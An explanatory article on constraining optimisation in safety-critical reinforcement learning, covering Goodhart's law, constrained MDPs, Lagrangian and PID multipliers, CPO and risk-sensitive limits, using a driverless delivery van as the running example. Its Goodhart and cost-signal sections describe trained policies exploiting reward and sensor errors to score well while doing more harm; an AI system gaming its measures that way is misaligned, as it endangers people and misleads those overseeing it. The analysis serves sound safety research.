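# Limits on optimisation in safety-critical systems: constraints, safe reinforcement learning and the level at which to apply them

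## Why limit how far a system is optimised?

A limit on optimisation is a restriction that engineers place on an automated system to keep it from raising its score in ways that cause harm. Engineers need such limits wherever a program learns its behaviour from a score instead of following rules that a person wrote. The limits matter most in safety-critical systems, such as self-driving cars, surgical robots and power grid controllers, where mistakes can injure people or wreck equipment. Much of the research on these limits comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

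### A delivery van and its reward

Suppose a company trains a driverless van to deliver parcels. Many times a minute, the van's computer reads the state, which consists of the van's position and speed, what the cameras pick up and how many parcels remain. It then picks an action, such as steering, accelerating or braking. The rule for picking an action in each state is the policy, which in current systems is usually a trained neural network. After each action, the company's software returns a number called the reward. The company wants fast deliveries, so the van earns one point for every parcel it drops off and nothing for anything else. An episode is one shift, from leaving the depot to coming back. Training runs through many episodes, mostly in simulation, and adjusts the network towards behaviour that earned more points.

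The standard mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution of starting states, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the present state and action settle the odds of what comes next, however the van got there. The discounted total of an episode's rewards is its return:

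G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[G]. Every parcel in the shift counts equally when γ = 1, but when γ = 0.9 a parcel delivered ten steps from now counts about 35% as much as one delivered now.

The company wants the van to deliver parcels without hurting pedestrians or anyone else, breaking the law or wearing out its tyres too quickly. J(π) includes only the parcel count, because the other goals are harder to measure. A measurable score that stands in for what its designers want is called a proxy objective.

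A more careful engineer could add the missing items, and people have tried. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed the rewards in published research on learned driving. They say such a reward should cover progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear, the passenger's experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Of the nine published rewards for which they could calculate the relevant scores, seven gave a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked.

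Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before driving would score worse than staying parked. If a completed trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −90, a policy that completes nine trips in ten and crashes on the other averages 0. A policy that crashes slightly less often therefore scores better than staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still score better than staying parked.

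These were research projects, one of them set in a racing video game, so the numbers do not describe cars on the road. Lenient rewards also have a practical use. If the penalty for collisions is high from the start, a policy that still drives badly may learn to stay still, because that earns more reward than driving, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true weight as the driving gets better.

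### Goodhart's law

A crude proxy can work well for a while. Early in training the van stalls, circles the block and misses addresses, so nearly anything that raises its parcel count also suits the company. Once those easy gains run out, the remaining ways to deliver more parcels are braking late, running amber lights and cutting the corner by the school gate. These raise the parcel count but worsen the outcome the company cared about.

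This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to later work by Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern. For a trained system, the law is useful as a claim about optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training or search pushes a policy towards high scores and away from its starting behaviour. The measure tracks the goal under light pressure but can stop tracking it under heavy pressure, and performance on the goal may then get worse as the score rises.

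Optimising a proxy reward harder can reduce the true return, but it does not always do so. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, built thousands of small artificial environments (grids, cliff edges, branching trees, random MDPs), gave each a true reward, and trained policies on proxies at varying distances from it. As they optimised the proxies harder, the true return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That is too often to ignore, though the share depends on the environments and proxies they sampled.

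The outcome depends partly on the kind of error in the measure. Write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is now the goal and ξ is the error. If the van's parcel scanner is occasionally off by one or two, the highest-scoring shifts are still mostly good shifts. If the scanner has a rare fault that can log a thousand deliveries that never happened, nearly all the highest-scoring shifts are ones where the fault occurred, and training for high scores will favour triggering it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) showed that if extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. With bell-curve errors the effect is very weak. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and found a "benign" case. When both follow bell curves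 and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation between score and goal fades as optimisation pressure increases, but the goal keeps rising. In another of their examples, with a heavy-tailed error tied to the goal, the goal falls to its minimum.

Engineers seldom know which of these cases applies. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the optimisation of general-purpose AI should be limited because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

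### Three kinds of limit

The company can limit its van during training, while the van drives, or by holding back the optimiser.

To set a limit in training, the company counts collisions as a cost, separate from the reward, and fixes a budget for it, say one collision per hundred shifts. Training then searches for the policy that delivers the most parcels while staying within the budget. The formal model is a constrained Markov decision process, an MDP with costs and budgets added. Once the van is on the road, the limit affects its driving only through what the network learned in training, and nothing checks individual actions.

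A block at run time checks the policy's actions before they are carried out. When a van's policy outputs "accelerate" with a cyclist ahead, a separate component uses a model of the road and the cyclist to calculate that the van could not stop in time, and sends a brake command instead. Researchers call such a component a shield when they compute it from a model of the environment. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, applied shields to collision avoidance in realistic driving simulators and to automated valet parking. The policy behind a shield may still choose dangerous actions, so the cyclist's safety depends on the override, which is only as reliable as its model.

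The company can restrict the optimiser without defining a collision. It might stop training early, before further gains in the score reduce performance on the real goal. Karwowski and colleagues derive an early-stopping method and prove that it avoids this drop. Or the company might keep the policy close to a reference policy, which is some trusted behaviour such as the recorded driving of its human couriers. A van that drives much like a courier is unlikely to find the shortcut through the pedestrian precinct, or an excellent new route that no courier ever thought of. Unlike a cost or a shield, restricting the optimiser offers some protection against harms that nobody remembered to list.

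### Penalties and constraints

Fining the van for each collision and keeping everything in one score is simpler, but it can still reward reckless driving. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments for studying safe training, was released with a similar example. A car earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision, so if trips pay well enough, it earns more by driving recklessly.

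Some made-up numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose the van has three driving styles and the company must pick one to use on every shift. The last three columns give the score per hundred shifts when each collision takes off 300, 450 or 600 points.

| Style | Parcels per 100 shifts | Collisions per 100 shifts | Fine of 300 | Fine of 450 | Fine of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
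| Brisk | 2,400 | 1 | 2,100 | 1,950 | 1,800 |
| Reckless | 3,000 | 2 | 2,400 | 2,100 | 1,800 |

Reckless driving scores highest when the fine is 300 or 450, and cautious driving scores highest when it is 600. The switch comes at 500, and brisk driving doesn't score highest at any fine. But if the company requires at most one collision per hundred shifts, brisk driving is the best style that meets the requirement.

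Now suppose the reckless style delivered 30,000 parcels. With a fine of 600 per collision, it would score 28,800 and win easily, because a large enough reward outweighs any fixed penalty. The constraint would still rule it out, since two collisions exceed the limit regardless of how many parcels it delivers.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same thing for the simple problem of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level ε. The right answer is x = arcsin ε. If a penalty replaces the constraint, so that the quantity to minimise is cos x + c·sin x, the answer is π/2 for every c below 1, which ignores the limit, and 0 for every c above 1, which keeps sin x lower than the limit requires and makes cos x larger than necessary. No value of c gives arcsin ε. For convex problems, where the trade-off curve has no such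 dents, the right coefficient does recover the constrained answer, but somebody has to find it. In one of their demonstrations, which trained a neural network with half of its connections removed, tuning the penalty took seven complete training runs.

Another objection to penalties is less mathematical but may matter more for safety. An outsider can check whether a system stays within a stated limit. With a penalty, an engineer can relax the safety requirement by lowering the coefficient, which looks like routine tuning.

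Constrained training often still uses a penalty. In OpenAI's account, however, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead of the size of the penalty, and the algorithm raises the penalty until the car meets that rate. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that designers can't know before training which penalty will produce which degree of safety. Too small a penalty yields unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may yield a policy that has learned nothing. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also favours building safety in, listing "safety as architecture, not as a penalty term" among the field's future directions.

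A constraint's cost function can be as wrong as a reward function. If a van's cost function counts only collisions, it assigns no cost when a cyclist swerves into a hedge to avoid the van. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of specifying what people want. They answer that "do not strike a human" stays the same from one job to the next, so a cost function that captures it should be easier to reuse than a reward written for one task. Ramirez and colleagues add that a policy can satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data. They would keep penalties for soft preferences. Fuel economy could be one of these, since the company can sensibly trade a little fuel for a little time without a hard limit.

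### The level of a constraint

Even a clear constraint such as "at most one collision per hundred shifts" does not specify the unit it applies to. That unit is the constraint's level, and the designer must make three choices about it.

The limit can apply on average or in every case. If the company can mix driving styles, the van could drive cautiously one day and recklessly the next. It would average one collision per hundred shifts, which is within the limit, and deliver 2,500 parcels, a hundred more than with the brisk style. But anyone crossing the street on a reckless day would face twice the average collision rate. The company could instead apply the limit to each shift. Ray and colleagues describe several versions in between. Applied to the van, one would cap the probability that the number of collisions in a shift exceeds some threshold, and another would cap the average number of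 collisions in the worst few shifts.

The limit can also apply at different layers of the system. At the lowest layer, it might govern motor commands and prevent acceleration while a person is within stopping distance. At a higher layer, it might govern the route and keep the van out of the school's street at half past three. Higher still, it might govern the dispatch software, which sets the number of parcels to load and therefore how rushed the shift will be.

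The time span over which consequences count also matters. A check that covers only the next two seconds makes the van brake for the cyclist in front of it, but still lets it park on a blind bend, where another driver may hit it ten minutes later.

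## How is a policy trained to stay within a cost limit?

Most methods penalise the policy for each unit of cost and adjust the size of the penalty during training. In practice the penalty tends to overshoot, and much of the research is about keeping the policy from far exceeding the cost limit while the penalty settles.

### Rewards, costs and budgets

The standard reference on constrained Markov decision processes, or CMDPs, is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. A CMDP can have several cost functions C₁, …, Cₘ, each with its own budget dᵢ. A cost function puts a number on every step, such as 1 if the van hits something and 0 if it doesn't. The expected cost of a policy π is

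J_Cᵢ(π) = E[Cᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γCᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ²Cᵢ(s₂, a₂) + …]

and the task is to find the policy with the highest expected return J(π) among those with J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i. This limits only the average cost. Limits on the worst episodes or on every state need other methods.

If the environment is small and engineers know its transition probabilities, linear programming can find exactly the best policy within the cost limit, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) note in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. A van that steers by camera has far too many states for that, so it has to learn by trial and error.

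Suppose the van can reach a district by two routes. The fast route earns a reward of 10 per trip and has a cost of 4, while the slow route earns 6 and has a cost of 1. The budget is an average cost of 2 per trip. Always taking the slow route would leave half the budget unused, so the van can take the fast route on some trips. If it does so with probability p, its average reward is 6 + 4p and its average cost is 1 + 3p. The cost reaches 2 when p = 1/3, so the best policy takes the fast route on one trip in three and earns an average reward of 7.33.

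In an ordinary finite MDP, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Under a cost limit, there may not be one, because randomising between actions can bring the expected cost exactly to the limit when no deterministic policy can.

### The Lagrange multiplier

The Lagrangian combines the return and the budget in one formula:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, a penalty of zero or more for each unit of cost above the limit. For the two routes, L = 6 + λ + p(4 − 3λ). If λ is below 4/3, L is highest when the van always takes the fast route. If λ is above 4/3, L is highest when it always takes the slow one. At exactly 4/3, every value of p scores 7.33, including p = 1, which has twice the permitted cost. So unless a designer happens to choose 4/3, a fixed penalty produces a policy that always takes the same route.

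The number 4/3 is the extra reward the van could earn if the budget were one unit larger. With a budget of 3, it could take the fast route two times in three and earn 8.67.

The multiplier also gives an upper bound on what a policy within budget can earn. For any λ, the highest possible value of L is the larger of 10 − 2λ and 6 + λ. No policy within budget can earn more than that, because the λ term never lowers its score. The bound is 10 when λ = 0 and 8 when λ = 1. It is lowest at λ = 4/3, where it equals 7.33, the reward of the best mixed policy. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best reward possible within budget, so here it is zero. If the van had to keep to a single route, the most it could earn within budget would be 6, and the gap would be 1.33.

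Paternain and colleagues proved that this holds for CMDPs in general, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019). The result is useful because the problem isn't convex in the policy, and non-convex problems often have a duality gap. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from this that constrained learning is no harder than unconstrained learning, "save for the relatively simple task of finding optimal dual variables" (the multipliers).

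That conclusion is too optimistic. In the route example, the right multiplier doesn't determine how often the van should take each route. Paternain and colleagues warn that a zero gap does not mean the problem can always be solved. For policies with a limited number of parameters, such as neural networks, they show only that the result holds approximately when the network is expressive enough.

### Primal-dual training

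Since nobody knows the right price in advance, the usual algorithm learns it alongside the policy. In optimisation theory the policy is the primal variable and the multiplier the dual variable, so the algorithm goes by the name of primal-dual training. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Adjust the network slightly to raise J(π) − λJ_C(π), holding λ fixed.
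3. Set λ to max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d)), where α is a small step size.

Training raises the penalty per unit of cost while the policy is over its cost limit and lowers it while the policy is under. Safe RLHF uses the same procedure to train language models.

Suppose the van starts with λ = 0 and α = 0.1, and in each round learns the best policy for the current λ. At first it takes the fast route, which is 2 over budget, so λ rises by 0.2 per round. After seven rounds λ is 1.4 and the van switches to the slow route. Now it is 1 under budget, so λ drops to 1.3 and the van switches back. From there λ cycles through 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3, and in each cycle the van takes the slow route for two rounds and the fast route for one.

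Averaged over the rounds, this is the optimal policy, with a cost of exactly 2, but the van never follows that policy in any single round. An engineer who stops training and installs the latest version gets a van that always takes the fast route or always takes the slow route.

A neural network changes its behaviour gradually, so its cost swings more slowly, but it can still swing because step 3 adds up all the past excess over the limit. If a policy spends fifty updates over the limit, λ keeps rising throughout, even while the policy is improving. When the cost finally reaches the limit, λ may be much too high, and it comes down only after the policy has spent a while being more cautious than necessary. λ can then fall too far. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes how this delay makes policies behave unsafely while λ is still small and too conservatively once it has grown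 large.

Achiam and colleagues saw a similar problem in one of their simulations. They rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and gave it a cost whenever it left a strip narrower than the circle. Primal-dual training kept the robot close to its cost limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. Running greatly increased the reward for leaving the strip, and the cost spiked before the multiplier had risen enough to offset the gain. Starting with a high multiplier doesn't fully prevent this, because the multiplier may have fallen by the time the robot learns a new skill. In tests with a simpler robot, a starting value of 1,000 kept the policy within its limit but could reduce the reward substantially.

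### Controlling the multiplier

Engineers have dealt with this sort of overshoot for a long time in thermostats and cruise control. In their terms, the update in step 3 is integral control, because it responds to the running total of past errors. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, added the other two parts of a standard industrial controller. If g = J_C(π) − d is the amount over budget, the multiplier becomes

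λ = max(0, K_P × g + K_I × (sum of past g) + K_D × (change in g))

The proportional term, with gain K_P, responds to the amount by which the cost currently exceeds the limit, and falls to zero once the cost is back within it. The derivative term, with gain K_D, responds to the trend in cost. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost has just risen from 15 to 22. The cost is still below the limit, so the integral term is falling, but the derivative term is already pushing the multiplier up.

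This method requires tuning three gains instead of one step size. According to the documentation for *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for testing safe learning, a high proportional gain makes the multiplier oscillate, too much derivative gain makes it react to noise, and too much integral gain makes it overreact to old errors.

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a newer controller called active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It estimates how much of the change in the cost comes from something other than the multiplier, such as noise or a newly learned skill, and adjusts the multiplier to cancel out that part.

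It also replaces the fixed budget with a target that tightens over time. If a policy starts with a steady cost of 60 and the budget is 25, the target after t updates is 25 + 35(1 + ct)e^(−ct), where c sets how fast the target tightens. With c = 0.1, the target is about 51 after ten updates and 26 after fifty. This avoids an abrupt correction at the start, but it allows costs above the budget early in training, which is fine in a simulator but much harder to accept on a real road.

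Zhang and colleagues measured the share of training that each method spent over the cost limit. In a task where a simulated car pushes an object, with the common learning algorithm PPO, the share was 68% for the classical multiplier, 62% for PID and 42% for ADRC, though runs varied by 11 to 19 percentage points either way. The result was clearer with another algorithm, TRPO, where the shares were 55%, 45% and 29% and the runs were more consistent. With a third algorithm, TD3, in a race-car task, ADRC barely helped, and the shares were 75%, 73% and 71%.

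ADRC is meant to avoid tuning each task by hand, but the paper's own sensitivity test only partly supports this. In the race-car task with PPO, lowering one gain from 1 to 0.01 cut the share of time spent over budget from 70% to 20%. Both figures are better than PID's 79%, but the improvement was much smaller with the gain at 1, so users would probably want to tune it.

### How much tuning does it take?

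Ramirez and colleagues tested their claim that constraints are easier to tune than fixed penalties. Their classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of the fixed penalties they tried gave an average of 70%, while the Lagrangian method did so with step sizes spanning several orders of magnitude. The method also solved their cosine problem, where no fixed penalty can work, but only after they gave the multiplier a proportional term with enough damping.

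Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), changing this rate noticeably changed the learning curves on a speed-limit task, especially for a method that uses a second network to predict a separate multiplier for each state. Achiam and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 for their primal-dual comparison and reported only the results for 0.01 because it worked better.

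A likely reason for the difference is that a policy generates its own training data, whereas a classifier trains on a fixed dataset. Each change in the multiplier changes which states the policy visits, and therefore the next cost estimate.

None of this favours fixed penalties. On the ant task, Achiam and colleagues found that a penalty of 1 produced a policy that incurred very high costs to gain reward, while a penalty of 5 produced one that never learned to earn any reward. The task therefore behaves much like the example with two routes, with the policy switching from one behaviour to the other at a penalty somewhere between 1 and 5. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports a similar comparison, in which learned multipliers led to fewer and smaller temperature violations than fixed ones. The controller with learned multipliers still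 broke its temperature limits early in training, before the multipliers had grown.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

A policy trained with a primal-dual method may meet the cost limit only at the end of training. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to keep every intermediate policy within the limit or close to it.

To do that, it has to predict the cost of a new policy before running it. CPO uses the current policy's recorded episodes to estimate the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is how much extra future cost action a brings in state s compared with the policy's usual behaviour there. The reward advantage A(s, a) is the same thing for reward. Each update then looks for the new policy π that maximises the average of A(s, a) subject to two conditions:

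J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d

average KL divergence between π and π_k ≤ δ

where π_k is the current policy. The first condition keeps the predicted cost within budget. The prediction relies on states that the old policy visited, so it works only if the new policy behaves similarly. The second condition takes care of that. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the set of policies within distance δ is the trust region. Achiam and colleagues set δ to 0.01 nats, the unit of KL divergence, so each update can change the policy only slightly.

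For a network with thousands of parameters, even this problem takes too much computation to solve exactly. CPO therefore approximates the reward and cost as straight lines near the current policy and the KL divergence as a quadratic curve, which leaves a small problem that it can solve quickly. The solution includes a multiplier, which CPO calculates afresh at every update. Because the multiplier doesn't accumulate from earlier violations, it doesn't lag the way it does in primal-dual training. CPO then shortens the step if needed until the predicted cost, estimated from the samples, is within the limit.

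Sometimes the policy is so far over the cost limit that no policy in the trust region meets it. CPO then takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost and ignores reward. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) took a different approach in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO). Their algorithm first takes a step that improves reward, ignoring cost, and then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. On four tasks, they reported that PCPO had less than a third of the constraint violations of earlier methods and earned about 15% more reward.

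Achiam and colleagues also proved a limit on how far one CPO update can go over budget:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from the new policy's choice of action. The abstract of their paper describes the method as having "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". With their settings of γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 5,600 × ε.

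The cost in their circle tasks is at most 1 per step, so the total discounted cost of any policy is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 200. If ε = 1, the bound allows a cost of more than 5,600, which is 28 times that maximum. With a cost limit of 10, ε would have to be below about 0.034 in every state for the bound to rule out anything. Shrinking the trust region would also tighten the bound, but keeping the excess over the limit to 1 when ε = 1 would take a δ of about 0.0000000003. That is roughly 30 million times smaller than the δ they used, and training would make almost no progress.

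Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that an update with a guarantee takes steps too small to be practical. The bound also assumes that CPO solves its problem exactly, but the implementation relies on samples and approximations. Yang and colleagues showed that the bound for PCPO is even looser when the policy starts above the cost limit.

So the case for CPO depends on experiments, and the early results were good. Achiam and colleagues tested it with a simple moving point, the ant and a humanoid. Besides the circle task, they used one in which the point and the ant collect apples and avoid bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all of these tests, while the primal-dual method they compared it with often overshot or undershot the limit.

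### Results on shared benchmarks

In 2020, Stooke and colleagues claimed the best results on OpenAI's Safety Gym with their PID multiplier. Much of the newer work uses Safety-Gymnasium. In its navigation tasks, a simulated robot earns reward for reaching goals or pressing buttons and incurs a cost for entering hazardous areas. In its locomotion tasks, it earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost for going too fast.

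Belouadah and colleagues compared twelve methods on nine of these tasks, with a cost budget of 25 per episode and five runs for each method. Their own method, CSPO, is a primal-dual algorithm with a correction that applies only when the policy is over budget. To avoid overshooting, the correction is smaller when the cost is more sensitive to small changes in the network. The table gives the return and then the cost for six of the tasks, averaged over the middle half of the results from the end of training.

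| Task | CSPO | PPO with classical multiplier | PPO with PID multiplier | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,417 / 26.4 | 6,213 / 18.3 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 1,639 / 28.1 |
| Point robot, reach goals | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 22.6 / 26.9 |
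| Car, reach goals | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 26.7 / 27.4 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 7.0 / 25.0 |

CPO ended over budget on three of the six tasks, despite its theoretical guarantees. The PID multiplier did well on two of the three speed-limit tasks. In navigation, it kept close to its budget but earned less than a third of the classical multiplier's return. A robot that reaches few goals can easily stay within its budget, so readers need the returns as well as the violation rates in Zhang and colleagues' table to rank the methods. PCPO had beaten CPO in the paper that introduced it, but here it earned 1,729 on the ant task, compared with CPO's 3,056.

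CSPO looks best in the table, though its inventors ran the comparison and chose one setting for locomotion and another for navigation. On a simulated cheetah task that the table leaves out, CSPO earned a reward of 2,008, well below the 2,871 earned by FOCOPS, a 2020 method that also stayed within the cost limit. On a swimming task, CSPO averaged 91, plus or minus 56. Many gaps between the leading methods are small enough that another laboratory could easily get a different ranking.

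The cost limit on this benchmark is high enough that a navigation policy with an average cost of 24 counts as safe, even though it regularly drives into hazards. These results show that current methods can hold an average cost near a chosen number in simulation, but not that they can make serious accidents rare.

### Errors in the cost signal

These methods assume that the cost function measures harm correctly, but it is as subject to Goodhart's law as a reward function. Constrained training may make errors in the cost function easier to exploit, because it pushes the policy up to the cost limit. When CPO holds the measured cost almost exactly at the limit, it leaves no margin for harm that the cost function misses.

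Suppose the van in the two-route example can also take a back lane, which earns a reward of 9 and has a true cost of 4. The van's sensors work badly there and record a cost of only 1. The best policy found in training now takes the lane two times in three and the fast route otherwise. Its average reward is 9.33 and its average measured cost is 2, exactly on budget. Its average true cost is 4, twice the budget, but nothing in the training data would look wrong.

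One response is to set a tighter budget. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) uses a safety margin, so that the policy can slightly exceed the budget it was trained on and still satisfy the real constraint. A margin also helps if the sensors undercount all costs by the same proportion. If they record half of every cost on the two original routes, the van will always take the fast route. Halving the budget to 1 restores the correct policy.

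Tightening the budget doesn't lower the true cost, which stays at 4 throughout. It makes the van take the back lane more often, because the lane has the lowest recorded cost for its reward. With a budget of 1.5, the van takes the lane five times in six, and with a budget of 1 it takes the lane every time.

Another response is to make the cost estimate pessimistic by adding a margin wherever it is uncertain. If the company knows that its sensors work badly in the lane and adds 3 to the recorded cost there, the lane looks worse than the fast route and the van goes back to the optimal policy. But if the company also adds 1 to the slow route to be careful, the slow route alone uses up the whole budget. The van then always takes the slow route, and the reward drops from 7.33 to 6.

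Achiam and colleagues tested one form of pessimism. They trained a second network to predict the chance that the robot would enter an unsafe area within the next few steps, and added that probability to the cost. This offset nearly all of the amount by which CPO still exceeded the cost limit. However, the simulator in their circle task calculates the cost directly from the robot's position, so the experiment tested errors in training, not in the definition of harm. The second network learned from the same labels as the cost function, so if those labels had left out a hazard, the network would not have learned to predict it.

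There is better evidence that errors in learned cost estimates can keep a policy from becoming safe. Many algorithms use a network called a safety critic to predict future costs, and some also use its predictions to set the multiplier. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), bias in the critic stopped the system from learning a safe policy, even with a known technique for reducing such bias. Setting the multiplier from the costs measured in each episode avoided the problem. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe the same weakness in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* If the critic is wrong, the multiplier can drift, and the policy can keep choosing actions with high reward and high cost.

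Measured costs solve that problem only when the measurements are right. In the back lane they are wrong, and training can't reveal the error without an independent check, such as inspecting the van for damage after its shifts.

A more cautious designer could require the policy to stay within budget under every plausible model of the world. The approach started from a duality gap of zero, but under this requirement the gap can be positive, and finding the best multiplier may not lead to the best policy within budget. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example of a positive gap, in which a transition probability is known only to lie within a range. The gap in this example closes only when the range shrinks to a single value, which removes the uncertainty the designer wanted to guard against.

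## Does a limit on average cost protect each case?

A limit on average cost does not protect each case. A policy can stay within the limit and still do serious harm in a few episodes, as long as it does little in the rest. Suppose the delivery company has two policies for its van. Under policy A, the van clips two kerbs on every shift, at a cost of 1 each. Under policy B, nothing goes wrong on 98% of shifts, and on the other 2% the van hits someone, at a cost of 100. Both policies have an average cost of 2 per shift, so both meet a limit of 2, and constrained training will pick whichever delivers more parcels.

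A limit on average cost does give some protection. If costs are never negative, an average of 2 means that at most 20% of shifts can cost 10 or more, and at most 2% can cost 100 or more. Policy B has as many shifts costing 100 as that average allows. To guarantee through the average alone that at most 1% of shifts cost 10 or more, the company would have to cut the budget to 0.1, which would also rule out policy A.

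### Five kinds of limit

Let C be the total cost of one episode. Lagrangian training and CPO enforce an expected constraint, E[C] ≤ d, which limits the average of C to at most d.

A chance constraint limits the probability that the cost C exceeds a threshold ℓ: P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε. If cost may exceed 10 on at most 1% of shifts, policy A passes and policy B fails. The simplest way to train for this is to replace each episode's cost with an indicator, 1 if C exceeds ℓ and 0 otherwise, and run ordinary constrained training with a budget of ε. However, the signal is sparse. If the true rate is 2%, a batch of 100 episodes contains about two that exceed the threshold, and the estimated rate has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. A chance constraint also ignores how far the cost exceeds ℓ, so a policy with a cost of 10,000 on 1% of shifts would pass.

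Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, takes severity into account. It is the average cost over the worst ε share of episodes. For the worst 5%, it is 2 under policy A. Under policy B, the worst 5% consists of 2% of shifts at 100 and 3% at 0, so CVaR is 40. The usual formula for training is

CVaR = the minimum over η of η + E[max(0, C − η)]/ε

which lets the algorithm adjust a threshold η alongside the policy and penalise only the cost above it. For policy B the minimum is at η = 0, which gives 2/0.05 = 40. Keeping CVaR at or below ℓ guarantees the chance constraint with the same ℓ and ε, but the estimate still depends on the few worst episodes.

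A per-state constraint limits the cost of every step instead of the total cost. The van might have to stay at least its stopping distance from any pedestrian at all times. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, distinguish per-step limits that hold in expectation, with high probability and almost surely. Their method aims for high probability. It records the highest step cost so far and adds up the increases in that maximum. Step costs of 1, 3, 2 and 5 produce increases of 1, 2, 0 and 2, which sum to 5, the cost of the worst step. This turns a limit on the worst step into a limit on a sum, which CPO-style updates can handle. The method keeps the mean of that sum plus a multiple of its variance below the limit.

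An almost-sure constraint is the strictest kind and requires C ≤ d with probability 1. Policy A meets an almost-sure limit of 10, but policy B doesn't. Sometimes no policy can meet one, as when a pedestrian steps out a metre ahead of a moving van and no action can stop the van in time. Zhao and colleagues consider strict per-step limits impractical in random environments, because the cost of a step may have no upper bound.

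### Making the remaining budget part of the state

Suppose the van has one trip left, the limit for the shift is 10 and the fast route costs 4. If it has used 5 so far, it can take the fast route. If it has used 8, it can't. The road looks the same either way, so a policy that sees only the road can't make the right choice in both situations. State augmentation solves this by adding the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at the limit and falls by the cost of each step:

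z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t

Sauté RL used this to train for almost-sure limits. It leaves the reward unchanged while z is zero or more and replaces it with minus infinity once z is negative, as Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) describe in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*.

Yu and colleagues apply the same device to an average limit. They track the total violation so far and penalise further violations more heavily as it grows, up to a maximum rate. They prove, for small environments with known cost functions, that the total violation over T steps grows no faster than roughly √T, so the average violation shrinks towards zero. But a surplus from careful driving can offset a later violation, so the average limit does not protect a person the van hits during that violation.

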